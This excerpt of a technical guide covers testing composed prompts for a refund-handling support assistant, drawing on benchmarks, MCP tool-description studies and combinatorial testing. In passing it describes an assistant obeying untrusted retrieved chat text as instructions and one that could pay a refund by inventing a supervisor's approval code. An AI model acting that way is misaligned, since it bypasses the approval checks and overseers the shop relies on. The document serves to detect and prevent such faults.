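Treating all retrieved text as instructions creates the opposite problem, because anyone who can save a document then has authority over the assistant. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for building customer-service agents, includes an invented chat thread between bank employees. One can't credit a customer's account a second time. A colleague replies that the tool resets overnight and suggests telling the customer that the money will arrive tomorrow. A later reply corrects this, explaining that the tool allows one credit per account in each conversation, followed by a 14-day wait. An assistant that found only the first reply and obeyed it would make a promise the bank could not keep, even though everyone in the thread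 was trying to help.

### What could give a text authority

Software could decide whether text is an instruction by its channel, treating text in the developer message as instructions and search results as data. This rule is easy to enforce, but the same search often returns both policies and chat threads, so it would treat them alike. A policy's status as an instruction, like its rank, would also depend on which message an engineer puts it in.

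The author is a better guide, since the legal department has a say over refunds and a colleague guessing in a chat does not. But authority usually covers only certain subjects. The engineer knows how to call the payment function but doesn't decide who deserves a refund. People with authority also write drafts and proposals. Another sample thread in τ^τ-Bench mentions both a rejected 1.5% fee on cash withdrawals and the final decision, a 1% fee capped at $2.50. Knowing that the responsible team wrote the thread doesn't show which fee applies.

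A third option is for the developer to grant authority explicitly. The vendor's template could include these lines:

- Approved documents in the returns-policy folder decide whether a customer gets a refund, and they override the tenant's refund setting.
- All other retrieved documents are for information only.
- Tool descriptions explain which function to use and how, not whether a customer is entitled to the result.

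When the developer's message tells the assistant to apply a retrieved policy, the policy gets its authority from that message, much as a contract can make a separate price list binding by referring to it. The low rank of tool messages then matters less, because the assistant is following the developer's instruction.

An explicit grant is the best of the three criteria because it can limit each source to its proper subject. It still depends on the other two, since the shop must control who can approve documents in the folder, and the software must show the model which folder each passage came from. The vendor also has to test whether its model follows the grant. The grant doesn't help if the policy is unclear or if two approved documents disagree.

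### One clause, two expected answers

Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, examined the written policies in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a model handles simulated customers of an airline or a shop. The benchmark compares the result with a single expected outcome. Cao found 15 points in the airline policy and two in the retail policy that were silent, ambiguous or contradictory enough for a competent agent to justify more than one action.

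The airline policy forbids changing the flights on a basic economy ticket, but it allows passengers on any reservation to change cabin "without changing the flights". It does not say whether a passenger can upgrade to economy first and then change flights under the economy rules.

Two tasks depend on this point. In Task 32, a passenger wants to switch to a nonstop flight and is willing to upgrade if necessary. The benchmark's expected response is to upgrade the ticket and then change the flight. In Task 45, a passenger with a family emergency asks for a refund, a later flight and insurance, and the expected response is to refuse all three requests. The table shows how often three models gave the expected responses in four attempts.

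| Model | Task 32: upgrade, then change | Task 45: refuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 2 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0 | 3 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 0 | 1 |

An agent fails Task 32 if it always refuses the two-step change, and fails Task 45 if it always offers it. Some failures had other causes. Mistral never mentioned an upgrade in Task 45 and failed by breaking other rules. In Task 32, each model once upgraded the ticket and changed the flight in a single call, which scored zero even though it produced the same booking.

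The passengers want different things, so a rule could reconcile the two answers. Cao suggests that agents should not propose an upgrade as a way around the restriction unless the passenger explicitly asks for it, but the airline policy contained no such rule. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, later revised the tasks but left the policy unchanged. The passenger in Task 32 now asks for the upgrade, and the one in Task 45 refuses to upgrade under any circumstances. Those two tests are now clearer, but the same question would arise with a passenger who has not considered upgrading.

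Another clause lets the agent offer a certificate for a delayed flight "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". In Task 27, the expected answer was a $150 certificate with no change to the booking. In one attempt, GPT-5 treated the clause as requiring a change, so it changed the flights and then issued the expected $150 certificate. It scored zero because the changed flights did not match the expected booking. Sierra later changed the expected answer to no certificate.

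Seven of the 50 airline tasks depended on such gaps. GPT-5 passed 32% of its attempts at these tasks, compared with 64.5% at the others. The other two models did about five percentage points worse on the seven tasks than on the rest. Cao argues that the seven tasks are not simply harder, because the strongest model's pass rate fell the most. The evidence is limited, since each model made only 28 attempts at these tasks, and at least seven of Kimi's ended in technical errors before it reached a decision about compensation.

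None of the 114 retail tasks were affected. The retail policy is unclear about whether a customer can cancel an order after modifying it, but the software rejects the cancellation however the agent reads the policy. The airline policy warns agents that the software does not check whether a passenger is eligible for a cancellation or compensation. The airline's rules are also more complicated, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the software's checks.

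### Company documents that disagree

In *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when documents disagree. They generated about 500,000 documents for an imaginary technology company, including emails, chats, support tickets and manuals. To create disagreements, they had a model write near-copies of existing documents with certain facts changed, sometimes in a different format, so a chat message might update a customer record. The model then wrote questions that required working out which document replaced the other.

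Twenty of the benchmark's 500 questions are of this kind, and each has two relevant documents. The researchers compared three search methods, using GPT-5.4 to write the answers for all three. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

| Search method | Relevant documents found, of 40 | Conflict questions answered correctly, of 20 | All questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
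| Keyword search | 33 | 18 | 68.8% |
| Agent searching the files with commands | 29 | 16 | 60.6% |
| Search by similarity of meaning | 22 | 12 | 51.4% |

All three methods did better on the conflict questions than on the benchmark as a whole. The methods that found more of the documents also answered more questions correctly, which suggests that finding the documents was a bigger obstacle than choosing between them. With 20 questions, though, one answer changes a score by five points.

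A correct answer doesn't always mean that the model resolved a conflict. Keyword search found 33 of the 40 documents, so it could have found both documents for at most 16 questions, yet GPT-5.4 answered 18 correctly. For at least two of those answers, the model must have relied on the newer document alone or on another document with the same facts.

In τ^τ-Bench, the question of which policy applies comes up earlier, while a coding agent is building a customer-service agent from a business's records. Outdated policies are hard to spot because the benchmark's instructions for generating email threads ban phrases such as "this supersedes earlier guidance". A later thread records a different decision and the business reason for it, and the coding agent has to work out from the dates and content which decision applies.

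Some conflicts can't be settled from the records. In one retail task, the records conflict on six points, including where refunds go. Only a simulated client knows the current rules, and it doesn't share them unless asked.

The best coding agent, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, produced agents that passed 23.9% of their test conversations, compared with 82.2% for agents built by experts who had the correct rules. In tasks with a client, agents averaged 0.16 out of 1 if their builder asked no questions and 0.50 if it asked at least four. Builders that ask more questions may also be better in other ways, so asking may not account for the whole difference. The benchmark does not separately score how agents handle disagreements between records, and the low pass rate also reflects missed rules, faulty software and overspending.

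The build stage is still a good time to settle such disagreements, because the builder can ask someone with authority, while the assistant on day 20 may have only the customer to ask.

### Date, version and scope

Three kinds of information can show which of two policies applies. A date can show which is newer, a version number can show that one replaced the other, and a statement of scope can show which purchases, products or customers each covers.

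The newer of two policies doesn't always apply, because a policy written in March may take effect in June and cover only purchases made from then on. Suppose the 14-day policy covers purchases from 1 June and the earlier policy allowed 30 days. A customer who bought a kettle on 20 May asks for a refund on 9 June, 20 days later. The 14-day policy is already in force, but the kettle still falls under the 30-day policy, so an assistant that simply followed the newer policy would wrongly refuse the refund.

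Version numbers help only in choosing between versions of the same document. Version 3 of the returns policy normally replaces version 2, unless version 3 is still a draft. The manager's setting and the legal department's policy are not versions of the same document, so version numbers can't settle which one applies.

Two policies don't conflict if their scopes don't overlap. If the 14-day rule is for online purchases and the 30-day rule is for purchases in the shop, each request falls under only one of them.

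### When the search leaves something out

The assistant receives matching passages, not whole documents. If the start date is on the first page of the returns policy and the 14-day window is on the third, it may get the window without the date. Sun and colleagues warn of a similar problem, in which one section of a document seems to answer a question but another rules that answer out. A label marking a policy as current can influence a model's choice only if the prompt includes it.

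The search may also return only one of two conflicting documents. If that is the current one, the answer will probably be right, but Sun and colleagues point out that if it is the outdated one, the system will report old information as fact. Telling the model to report conflicts does not help in this case, because the prompt contains no conflict.

The shop's assistant could change its answer during a conversation. The manager's 30-day setting is in every prompt, but the legal policy appears only when the search finds it. If the customer asks about "sending the kettle back", the search might miss the policy, and the assistant would offer a refund. The customer might then write "returns policy", which could lead the search to find it and the assistant to refuse. The risk grows with the number of documents. When Sun and colleagues increased their collection from 5,000 documents to about 512,000,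 keyword search and similarity search both found a smaller share of the relevant documents.

The shop can reduce these problems by storing each policy's start date, version and scope as separate fields, which the software attaches to every passage from that policy. The shop should also remove policies that no longer apply to anyone, but it should keep the 30-day policy on 1 June because that policy still covers the kettle bought on 20 May. The software can use the purchase date to select the right policy before the search begins.

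### Poor tool descriptions

Many tools reach models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced. A program called an MCP server gives the model the name, description and list of inputs for each tool it offers. The model doesn't see the tools' code, so it depends on this text to decide which one to call.

In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 10,831 public MCP servers in March 2025. They used a language model to compare tool descriptions with the code and sorted the problems into 18 types, six of which are in this table.

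| Problem | Cases |
|---|---|
| The tool's name is repeated elsewhere | 7,894 |
| The explanation of what the tool does is confusing | 3,572 |
| The meaning of an input is wrong | 3,449 |
| The description does not explain what the tool returns | 3,093 |
| The description does not state when to call the tool | 2,972 |
| Side effects are missing | 773 |

The paper equates the 7,894 repeated names with 73% of servers, but elsewhere it counts tools or "cases", so its other figures can't be reliably converted into percentages. It also reports no check of how accurately the language model identified problems.

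The fifth problem in the table matters most for the refund example. Wang and colleagues consider a description defective if it doesn't tell the agent when to call the tool. By that standard, the engineer was right to include "whenever a customer asks for money back". The mistake was writing a condition that also seems to determine who gets a refund. A developer therefore can't solve the problem by removing every command from tool descriptions.

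Tool authors also have a reason to make their descriptions persuasive. Wang and colleagues put together ten groups of five real servers that did the same job and rewrote one server's description in each group to meet their standard. GPT-4o mini, an old, small model, chose the rewritten server for 72% of 1,000 requests, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The researchers do not report how often it chose those servers before the rewriting, so the new descriptions may have raised the rate by less than 52 percentage points.

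### Descriptions that do not match the code

A clear description can still be false. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. Of these tools, 2,170 had no description. The researchers compared description and code for the other 17,030 and found mismatches in 1,907, or 11.2%. 35% of the servers had at least one mismatched tool.

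The most common problem, found in 35.4% of the mismatched descriptions, was that they described something the code did not do. About a quarter left out the tool's side effects, such as changing files or sending data elsewhere. Just 183 servers accounted for 60% of the mismatches.

A language model made these comparisons too, but people checked a sample. Of 200 tools the model had flagged, 8 had no mismatch, and of 200 it had passed, 5 had one. If the same error rates hold for all 17,030 tools, the model missed about 380 mismatches, and the true share is closer to 13%. That estimate is rough because it depends on only five missed cases.

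Many of these errors can happen by accident. A programmer may change the code and forget to update the description, or describe a feature before finishing it. MCP's Python software can also take a tool's description from a comment in the code, so a note meant for other programmers can end up in a model's prompt.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues found a tool that places orders on a financial exchange. According to its description, the user must explicitly approve each order before it goes through, but the code submits the order immediately. Suppose the description of issue_refund similarly stated that a supervisor would approve every refund before payment. The assistant could then call the function while trying to follow the template's rule, and the customer would get the money without anyone's approval. The instructions in the prompt don't conflict with each other here, so checking the text for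 contradictions would not reveal the problem, and someone has to compare the description with the code.

### Two tools with the same name

Two servers can easily offer tools with the same name, since names such as "read_file" and "send_email" are natural choices. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, tested how four applications that connect models to tools handle this. The coding application Cursor added the server's name to each tool's name so that the model could tell them apart. But when running a tool, Cursor ignored the server's name and ran whichever tool came first in its list, even if the model had chosen the other. The list's order depended on the order of the servers in a settings file.

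Suppose the shop uses one service for card payments and another for gift cards, and both offer a tool called issue_refund. The fault that Li and Gao found could make the application send a refund to the customer's card even though the assistant had correctly chosen the gift-card tool. Better instructions would not help, because the model had already made the right choice.

Even when the application runs the right tool, a shared name can make other instructions ambiguous. If the template limits issue_refund to orders under $100, the limit could apply to one service or to both. Distinct names such as refund_card and refund_gift_card solve this if the vendor also updates every instruction that mentions the old name.

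### The refund command and the approval rule

The same three criteria apply when the tool description's command conflicts with the template's approval rule. If both fragments arrive in the developer message, the model can't use the channel to decide which prevails. Knowing who wrote each line could resolve the conflict, because the product team decides when refunds need approval and the engineer does not, but the prompt doesn't include that information.

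An explicit grant does settle it. If tool descriptions explain only which function to use and how, the engineer's line means issue_refund is the function for paying refunds and no longer requires a payment for every request. The table compares the two readings, with both refund windows still in the prompt.

| Request | Description as a command | Description as a guide to the function |
|---|---|---|
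| Day 10, no approval | Pay | Ask a supervisor |
| Day 10, with approval | Pay | Pay |
| Day 20, with approval | Pay | Find out which refund window applies |
| Day 40, no approval | Pay | Refuse |

Under the narrower reading, the assistant still needs to know which window applies on day 20, because the template requires a supervisor's approval but has no provision for that approval to override the returns policy.

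Correcting the description would be better still, because the assistant wouldn't have to reinterpret it on every request. The engineer could write: "Pays an approved refund to the customer's original payment method. Use it only after a supervisor has approved the refund. Requires the order number, the amount and the supervisor's approval code. The payment is immediate." The new text still specifies when to call the function, as Wang and colleagues recommend, but leaves the decision about the refund to the supervisor and the shop's policies.

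The payment system must also check the approval code. Otherwise, the new description would be false in the same way as the exchange tool's, and the assistant could pay a refund by making up a code.

If another company runs the payment tool, the vendor may not be able to edit the tool's description or code. The vendor can instead put its own function between the model and the tool, with its own name and description. That function checks the approval code and only then calls the other company's tool. The tool's original description never enters the prompt.

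## How to test a composed prompt

A vendor can check its template, each tenant's settings and every tool description separately and find nothing wrong, because conflicts appear only when the software joins them. Even compatible instructions can fail together. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, gave three models 22 writing rules, first one at a time and then in every pair. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always followed the rules to use exactly five bullet points and to include a section listing assumptions when it received them separately. When it received them together, it never satisfied both, although the assumptions could have been among the five bullets.

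To decide whether a pair did worse than expected, the researchers compared the rate at which the model kept both rules with the product of the two separate rates:

interaction = P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B)

When given each rule alone, Sonnet included three numbered citations 90% of the time and two named sources 85% of the time. If the rules had no effect on each other, it would have followed both about 77% of the time when given them together. It did so 5% of the time, for an interaction of about −0.71.

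Fifteen of the 231 pairs were logically impossible, such as a reply in JSON with a markdown heading. Depending on the model, between 23 and 34 of the other 216 did significantly worse than expected, and between 27 and 48 did significantly better. Separate tests can therefore underestimate as well as overestimate how well a pair will do.

Testing rules in pairs isn't enough either. GPT-5-mini had the fewest conflicting pairs of the three models, but it followed only 20% of the rules when given 20 at once, compared with 60% for Sonnet.

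Anthropic had a similar problem in April 2026, when it added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited final replies to 100 words and text between tool calls to 25 words. The line passed several weeks of internal tests. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, it then made the agent's coding worse when combined with other prompt changes. Engineers removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the line four days after releasing it.

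*Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) notes that methods for testing a model by varying its input offer little support for complex prompt assembly. A vendor therefore has to build its own procedure: render the real prompt, check its text, run it, score the output against each rule, and repeat these steps whenever a fragment changes.

### Render the real prompt

Tests should use the text the model receives, generated by the same code that serves customers, because the source files can differ from it. According to Anthropic, for example, Claude Code removes certain comments from its instruction files before loading them, so a person who opens a file can see notes that the model never gets.

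An instruction may also be missing from the prompt. Anthropic says that when Claude ignores an instruction, the usual cause is that the file containing it didn't load, loaded from an unexpected place, or was overridden by another file. A developer can use the /context command to check what a session has loaded before rewriting anything.

If the prompt has optional sections, the tester must decide which to include. The system prompt of Google's Gemini CLI exists only as separate pieces of code, so Mason (2026), in *Arbiter*, wrote a program that joined them with every optional section switched on. This makes conflicts most likely to appear, but it may produce a prompt that no user ever gets.

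The vendor should therefore also read prompts from real requests. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes how staff read transcripts of the company's own Claude Code sessions and found several conflicting messages in a single request. One message left documentation to the model's judgment, and another banned code comments. The system prompt, skills and user requests all contributed to these conflicts, so checking any one of them alone could have missed the problem.

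### Check the text by rule

*Arbiter*, a method for finding contradictions in system prompts, combines a search by fixed rules with open-ended reading by several models. Mason released it in March 2026 and corrected the paper in October.

For the rule-based search, Mason divided Claude Code's 1,490-line prompt into 56 blocks and labelled each by hand. The labels record what a block is about, which tools or topics it governs, and whether it requires, forbids, advises or informs. Five rules define what to look for in a pair of blocks, such as one block requiring what another forbids. Applying every rule to every pairing would take about 15,680 comparisons. The labels cut this to between 100 and 200 because, for example, two blocks that govern different tools need no check for a contradiction.

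The search found 21 problems:

| Problem | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contradiction | 4 | Always use TodoWrite, a task-list tool, but never use it when committing code |
| Overlap | 13 | Three differently worded copies of a rule to read a file before editing it |
| Unclear priority | 2 | General advice to work in parallel, but a fixed sequence for commits |
| Hidden dependency | 2 | Planning mode restricts the editing tools, while another rule bans editing files through the command line |

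All four direct contradictions concerned TodoWrite. Mason calls them critical, but a sensible reader could treat the ban on TodoWrite as an exception for commits, and a model might too. Mason notes in a separate paper that Arbiter's analysis doesn't measure how an agent behaves when it runs. A text check can therefore identify a risky pair of instructions, but it can't show how a model will handle them.

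According to Mason, 20 of the 21 problems could be found without running a model. The exception was the gap in planning mode, which requires working out how several rules interact. But that count holds only if somebody has already labelled the blocks, and three of Arbiter's five rules use a language model to compare them. Mason's labels were both the result and the standard for judging it, and no second person labelled the prompt, so the method's accuracy is unknown.

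The labels would be the most useful part for the shop to copy. If the vendor labels both the approval rule and the tool description as governing issue_refund, a program can pair the two lines for comparison even though they contain no opposing words.

### Ask models to read the whole prompt

Rules find only the kinds of problems that someone has thought of. To find others, Mason asked models to read a prompt carefully and note anything interesting. Each model received the earlier models' findings and an instruction not to repeat them, then voted on whether another reading would be worthwhile.

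Ten models produced 116 findings about Claude Code's prompt, two produced 15 about OpenAI's Codex CLI, and three produced 21 about Gemini CLI. The total cost was about 27 cents, excluding one reading covered by a subscription.

The prompts had different kinds of problems. Claude Code's prompt was a single document in which general rules for one feature contradicted the specific steps for another. Mason suspects that different teams wrote the conflicting instructions, or that one team wrote them at different times.

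Gemini CLI's prompt was modular, and its worst problems arose between modules that worked correctly alone. One module let users save preferences. Another replaced long conversations with a summary in a fixed format that had no field for saved preferences, so they would disappear. In another case, one rule required a sentence of explanation before every tool call and another limited output to fewer than three lines, so an agent that needs several tool calls can't follow both.

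Codex CLI's shorter, simpler prompt had fewer and milder problems. Mason now presents the link between a prompt's structure and its faults as a hypothesis, because the study had only one prompt of each type and examined Claude Code's prompt far more thoroughly.

The October version also withdraws or weakens three claims about the method:

- Mason had written that reading continued until three models in a row voted to stop. This was true only for Claude Code. For the other two prompts, it ended at the first such vote.
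- The paper had named human review and agreement between models as safeguards against invented findings. Mason recorded no human verdict on any finding, and the instruction not to repeat earlier findings prevented models from confirming one another's.
- Mason had claimed that different models discover different classes of problem. The instruction not to repeat findings could produce the same pattern, and Mason never tested one model several times for comparison.

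So nobody knows how many of the 152 findings are correct. The votes are also a weak guide to when to stop. The last three models to read Claude Code's prompt all voted to stop, but two of them had just added 14 and 8 new findings. Mason also cites a fix by Google as confirmation of the lost preferences, but Google was fixing a different fault, an endless loop in the summarizing step.

The prompt is out of date. By July 2026, Anthropic had removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. The method is still useful for other prompts if a person checks each finding.

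Checking a prompt for conflicts should be a separate task from responding to it, but the same model can do both. The models in ConInstruct found most conflicts when asked to look for them, though they rarely mentioned any while writing. Mason therefore goes too far in arguing that the agent that resolves a conflict can't be the one that detects it. Claude Code's /doctor prompt-audit command has Claude look for contradictory or outdated instruction files and propose edits. It changes nothing until the user agrees, which is a sensible precaution because models also report conflicts that don't exist.

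### What prompt linters miss

A linter is a program that checks text against fixed patterns. Patsakis and colleagues ran one called PromptLint on their 407 system prompts. It flagged overlong sentences in 95% of them, vague quantities in 87% and inconsistent terminology in 81%. A warning that applies to nearly every prompt does little to help a developer decide what to fix. The number of overlong sentences also rose almost exactly in line with the prompt's length.

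PromptLint reported possible passwords or keys in four prompts, but the researchers found only instructions about how to handle them. Matching words rather than meaning causes such false alarms and also misses real conflicts. A linter can flag "always" and "never" near the same tool name, but it can't detect that two refund windows conflict when a customer requests a refund on day 20. If it checks each file separately, it won't compare the windows at all.

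Linters are better at finding references that may go out of date. Patsakis and colleagues counted 922 dates, web links, version numbers and similar items in one Anthropic prompt. Most were repeats, and the 753 mentions of models used only 15 distinct names. A person can check 15 names in a few minutes, and a program can list them again after each edit.

### Choose which prompts to run

Suppose the support vendor has 3 templates, 4 tenant profiles, 5 versions of the returns policy and 2 sets of tools. They combine into 3 × 4 × 5 × 2 = 120 prompts. *Pairwise coverage* is a way to choose a smaller set in which every value of each component appears at least once with every value of each other component.

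Each prompt contains only one of the 20 pairs of policy and tenant, so testing every pair takes at least 20 prompts. The table shows that 20 are enough. In each cell, the letter is the template and the number is the tool set.

| | Tenant 1 | Tenant 2 | Tenant 3 | Tenant 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | A1 | B2 | C1 | A2 |
| Policy 2 | B2 | C1 | A2 | B1 |
| Policy 3 | C1 | A2 | B1 | C2 |
| Policy 4 | A2 | B1 | C2 | A1 |
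| Policy 5 | B1 | C2 | A1 | B2 |

Every row and every column contains all three templates and both tool sets. All six combinations of template and tool set also appear, so the 20 prompts cover all 71 pairs.

The technique comes from software testing. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, gives an example in which 10 tests cover every pair of settings in a system with 72 configurations. Free tools such as ACTS and PICT can generate the list of tests and leave out combinations that can't occur. In an example from *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), these exclusions reduce 36 combinations to 34. The vendor might similarly exclude combinations that include a tool set the tenant hasn't bought.

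A smaller experiment can estimate which fragments matter most, but may leave pairs untested. *TCARD* (2026) describes a study of 15 optional prompt fragments, with exactly three in each prompt. The researchers' budget allowed 21 of the 455 possible prompts. Each prompt contains three pairs, so 21 prompts can cover at most 63 of the 105 possible pairs.

Pairwise coverage misses faults that need three or more particular values together. For example, template A never appears with policy 2 and tenant 1 in the table, so the tests can't reveal a fault specific to that combination. The 20 prompts cover 80 of the 154 three-way combinations, and covering them all takes 60 prompts.

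Kuhn and colleagues warn that pairwise tests may miss 10% to 40% of a system's bugs, or more. In a NASA application they describe, a single value triggered 67% of failures, one or two values triggered 93%, and three or fewer triggered 98%. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that nearly all software failures involve one to six factors. These figures come from conventional software. Faults in prompts may depend on larger combinations, because a model reads all its instructions at once.

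The conflict over the refund window involves three factors: the tenant's setting, the policy and the date of the request. If the vendor treated the date as another component in a pairwise design, the tests might never combine the 30-day setting, the 14-day policy and day 20. The vendor should instead send every test request to each of the 20 prompts, which is how Kuhn and colleagues recommend testing configurations. The tests then combine each date with every pair of setting and policy.

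### Choose requests where the rules disagree

On an approved request at day 10, all four fragments lead to a refund, so a correct result shows nothing about which one prevails. The vendor needs requests for which the instructions require different actions. These seven would do for the shop:

| Request | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Day 10, approved | Whether the assistant pays without reporting a false conflict |
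| Day 10, not approved | The approval rule against the tool description |
| Day 14, approved | The last day on which both windows allow a refund |
| Day 15, approved | The first day on which the windows disagree |
| Day 20, approved | The two windows, away from either limit |
| Day 30, approved | The last day on which the windows disagree |
| Day 31, approved | Both windows against the tool description |

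The supervisor has approved six of the requests so that a missing approval can't explain a refusal. Testing the days on either side of each limit can reveal a model that counts incorrectly. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a cash machine that should allow withdrawals of up to $300 but whose code allows only amounts below $300. A test with exactly $300 would find the mistake, but a test with $305 would miss it. A tenant with a 60-day window needs different dates, which software can calculate from the settings.

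The tests should use a copy of the payment tool that records calls without moving money.

### Run each test many times

The same prompt can produce different actions on different runs. If the assistant wrongly pays in 10% of runs, ten runs have a 65% chance of showing the error at least once, and 30 runs have a 96% chance. Even after 30 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, at the 95% confidence level.

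Testing seven requests on each of 20 prompts gives 140 cases, or 1,400 runs if each case is run ten times. The vendor could start with a few runs per case and add more where the results vary or a mistake would be serious.

A composed prompt needs to be tested in a variety of versions, which more runs of one version can't replace. Anand and Chattaraj tested whether having a model reorganize a list of instructions made other models follow it better. For Sonnet, the reorganized version did 1.2 percentage points worse across 1,200 comparisons, and the drop was statistically significant on a standard test (p = 0.03). But many of those comparisons shared the same list of instructions. When the researchers treated each list as one unit, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.49).

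The vendor should also swap the order and the contents of the conflicting fragments, since counterbalancing requires both. If there are many fragments, the vendor can use Kuhn and colleagues' method for sequences of events. Running the list forwards and then backwards puts every pair in both orders with only two tests. But a fragment in the middle stays in the middle, so two orders can't fully test the effect of position.

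The other change is to remove one fragment and run the request again. If the assistant stops paying unapproved refunds once the command in the tool description is gone, that command contributed to the problem. Some text has to stay, because removing it would break tool calls or security rules. When a rule appears more than once, the tester should remove all the copies together. Deleting only one of the three copies of the rule about reading files might change nothing, even though the rule matters.

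### Score each rule

Task completion is a poor measure of whether a composed prompt works. On day 20, an assistant that pays and one that refuses can both close the case politely. Agents that lost rules when they switched skills also completed tasks, which hid the loss. In one of Anand and Chattaraj's examples, GPT-5-mini received eight rules and wrote valid JSON, as one of them required. Doing so broke four of the others, but the output showed no sign of an error.

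Four measures give a fuller picture:

- **Rules kept:** the share of replies that follow each rule, counted separately. A rule that should lose a conflict doesn't count as broken when the model overrides it.
- **Choice of winner:** how often each conflicting instruction prevails, with replies that follow neither in a category of their own.
- **Stability:** how often two runs of the same case lead to the same action.
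- **Disclosure:** how often the model reports a real conflict, and how often it reports one that doesn't exist.

Suppose the vendor runs the approved day-20 request 40 times, 20 in each order. These results are invented:

| Order of the fragments | Refuses | Refunds | Holds for staff | Chance that two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day setting, then 14-day policy | 18 | 1 | 1 | 81% |
| 14-day policy, then 30-day setting | 8 | 9 | 3 | 35% |

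The assistant follows the 14-day policy in 26 of the 36 runs (72%) where it picks a side. The rate depends on order, at 95% when the policy comes last and 47% when it comes first.

The last column shows the percentage of pairs of runs that match. Twenty runs form 190 pairs. In the first row, the 18 refusals form 153 matching pairs, and 153 / 190 is 81%. High agreement doesn't mean the decision is right, because an assistant that always ignores the approval rule would have 100% agreement.

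To measure disclosure, the vendor needs requests with and without a conflict, like those He and colleagues used. For the shop, reporting that the windows conflict is correct on day 20 but a false alarm on day 10. The vendor should count messages to customers separately from log entries, because they have different readers.

Someone must also decide what the correct result is. Kuhn and colleagues point out that 1,000 test inputs are of little use if nobody knows what the system should do with them. If the shop hasn't chosen between 14 and 30 days, the test can record which window the model applies but can't mark either as wrong. It can still mark a half-price refund as a failure, because neither rule allows one.

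A program can check most of the results by reading the tool calls, the amount and the approval code. The checks need testing too. When Anand and Chattaraj reviewed an early version of their checks, the corrections changed 8% of the verdicts. In a later comparison with about 500 human labels, 18 of the 19 checks matched the labels every time, and the check for named sources matched 80% of the time. The comparison also revealed a faulty check that had counted a line of formatting as a short title. Because they had saved every reply, they could correct the scores without running the models again.

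### Repeat after every change

Prompts change often. Patsakis and colleagues compared 12 published versions of the prompt for Claude Sonnet models and found that the average update added or removed a total of 1,319 words. The tests should run whenever the prompt changes, including when someone saves a new tenant setting or approves a new policy.

The vendor needs to rerun only the prompts that a change could affect. If policy 3 changes, those are the four prompts in its row. A change to one tenant's settings affects five prompts, and a change to one template affects six or seven. A new tenant adds five prompts, one for each policy. If the assembly code changes, every prompt could change, so the vendor should rerun all 20.

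The vendor should also rerun all its tests when it changes the model, even if the prompt stays the same. *AgentAssay* (2026), which describes a method for retesting agents, measures model coverage as the number of models tested divided by the number the agent is meant to support. A vendor that supports four models and has tested one scores 25%. The method multiplies this score by four other coverage scores and takes the fifth root, so a zero on any of the five makes the overall score zero.

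Anthropic's engineers added the length limit to Claude Code's system prompt while preparing for Opus 4.7, which tends to write long replies, but it also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic says it will now run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the prompt and continue to remove lines to measure their effects. It also plans to gradually release changes that could make the model less capable.

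The vendor should save each request that exposed a fault, with its expected result, and rerun it after later edits. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (2025) warns that a new developer may delete an odd-looking phrase without knowing that it prevents an old problem. A saved test would catch the problem if it returned, and a comment beside the phrase could prevent the deletion. In Claude Code's instruction files, the comment takes up no space in the prompt because the software removes it before the model reads the file.

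## Who is responsible for a composed instruction

Suppose the shop's assistant refunds a kettle on day 10 without a supervisor's approval. Both refund windows allow the refund, so it breaks only the template's approval rule. The vendor's product team wrote that rule, an engineer wrote the line that tells the assistant to pay whenever a customer asks, and the vendor's software put both lines in one prompt. Asking who is responsible could mean any of three things:

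- which fragment caused the payment
- who had a duty to prevent it
- who is liable, meaning who has to pay for the loss

The answers may point to different parties. The engineer's line may have triggered the payment, but perhaps only the vendor could have tested the two lines together, and the shop lost the money. Experiments can help a lot in finding the cause, but duty and liability also depend on what each party knew, could have done and had promised.

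### Recording what the model received

No one can investigate a composed prompt later unless it was saved. A *provenance record* is a log of the fragments, versions and authors behind a particular composed prompt. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the record for each response must capture the prompt, the retrieved context, the template and the model configuration. For retrieved text, it should also list the passages the search returned, their source documents and similarity scores, and the access filter used.

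For the kettle, part of the record might look like this:

| Position | Fragment | Version | Author | Why it was in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Template | 41 | Vendor's product team | Loads for every request |
| 2 | Refund setting | Saved 3 March | Support manager | Loads for every request to this shop |
| 3 | Returns policy, page 3 | 2 | Legal department | Matched the customer's question |
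| 4 | Description of issue_refund | 1.8 | Payment engineer | The shop uses this tool |

The vendor should also store the finished text, because version numbers are useless if the files they refer to disappear. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) no longer had the source of one version of its own prompts and had to rely on logged requests. Hashes are short codes computed from a text that change when the text does, but comparing hashes of whole prompts wouldn't have worked because every prompt also contained text specific to its run. The study had to extract the fixed passages from 32 runs and compare those. A vendor can avoid this work by hashing each fragment separately.

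Some entries are better evidence than others. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such records, classifies links by whether the running software emits them, a person or model infers them afterwards, or the agent reports them. The software can log that the 14-day policy was in the prompt. If the assistant writes that it followed the policy, that is only a self-report, and the assistant may be wrong about why it acted.

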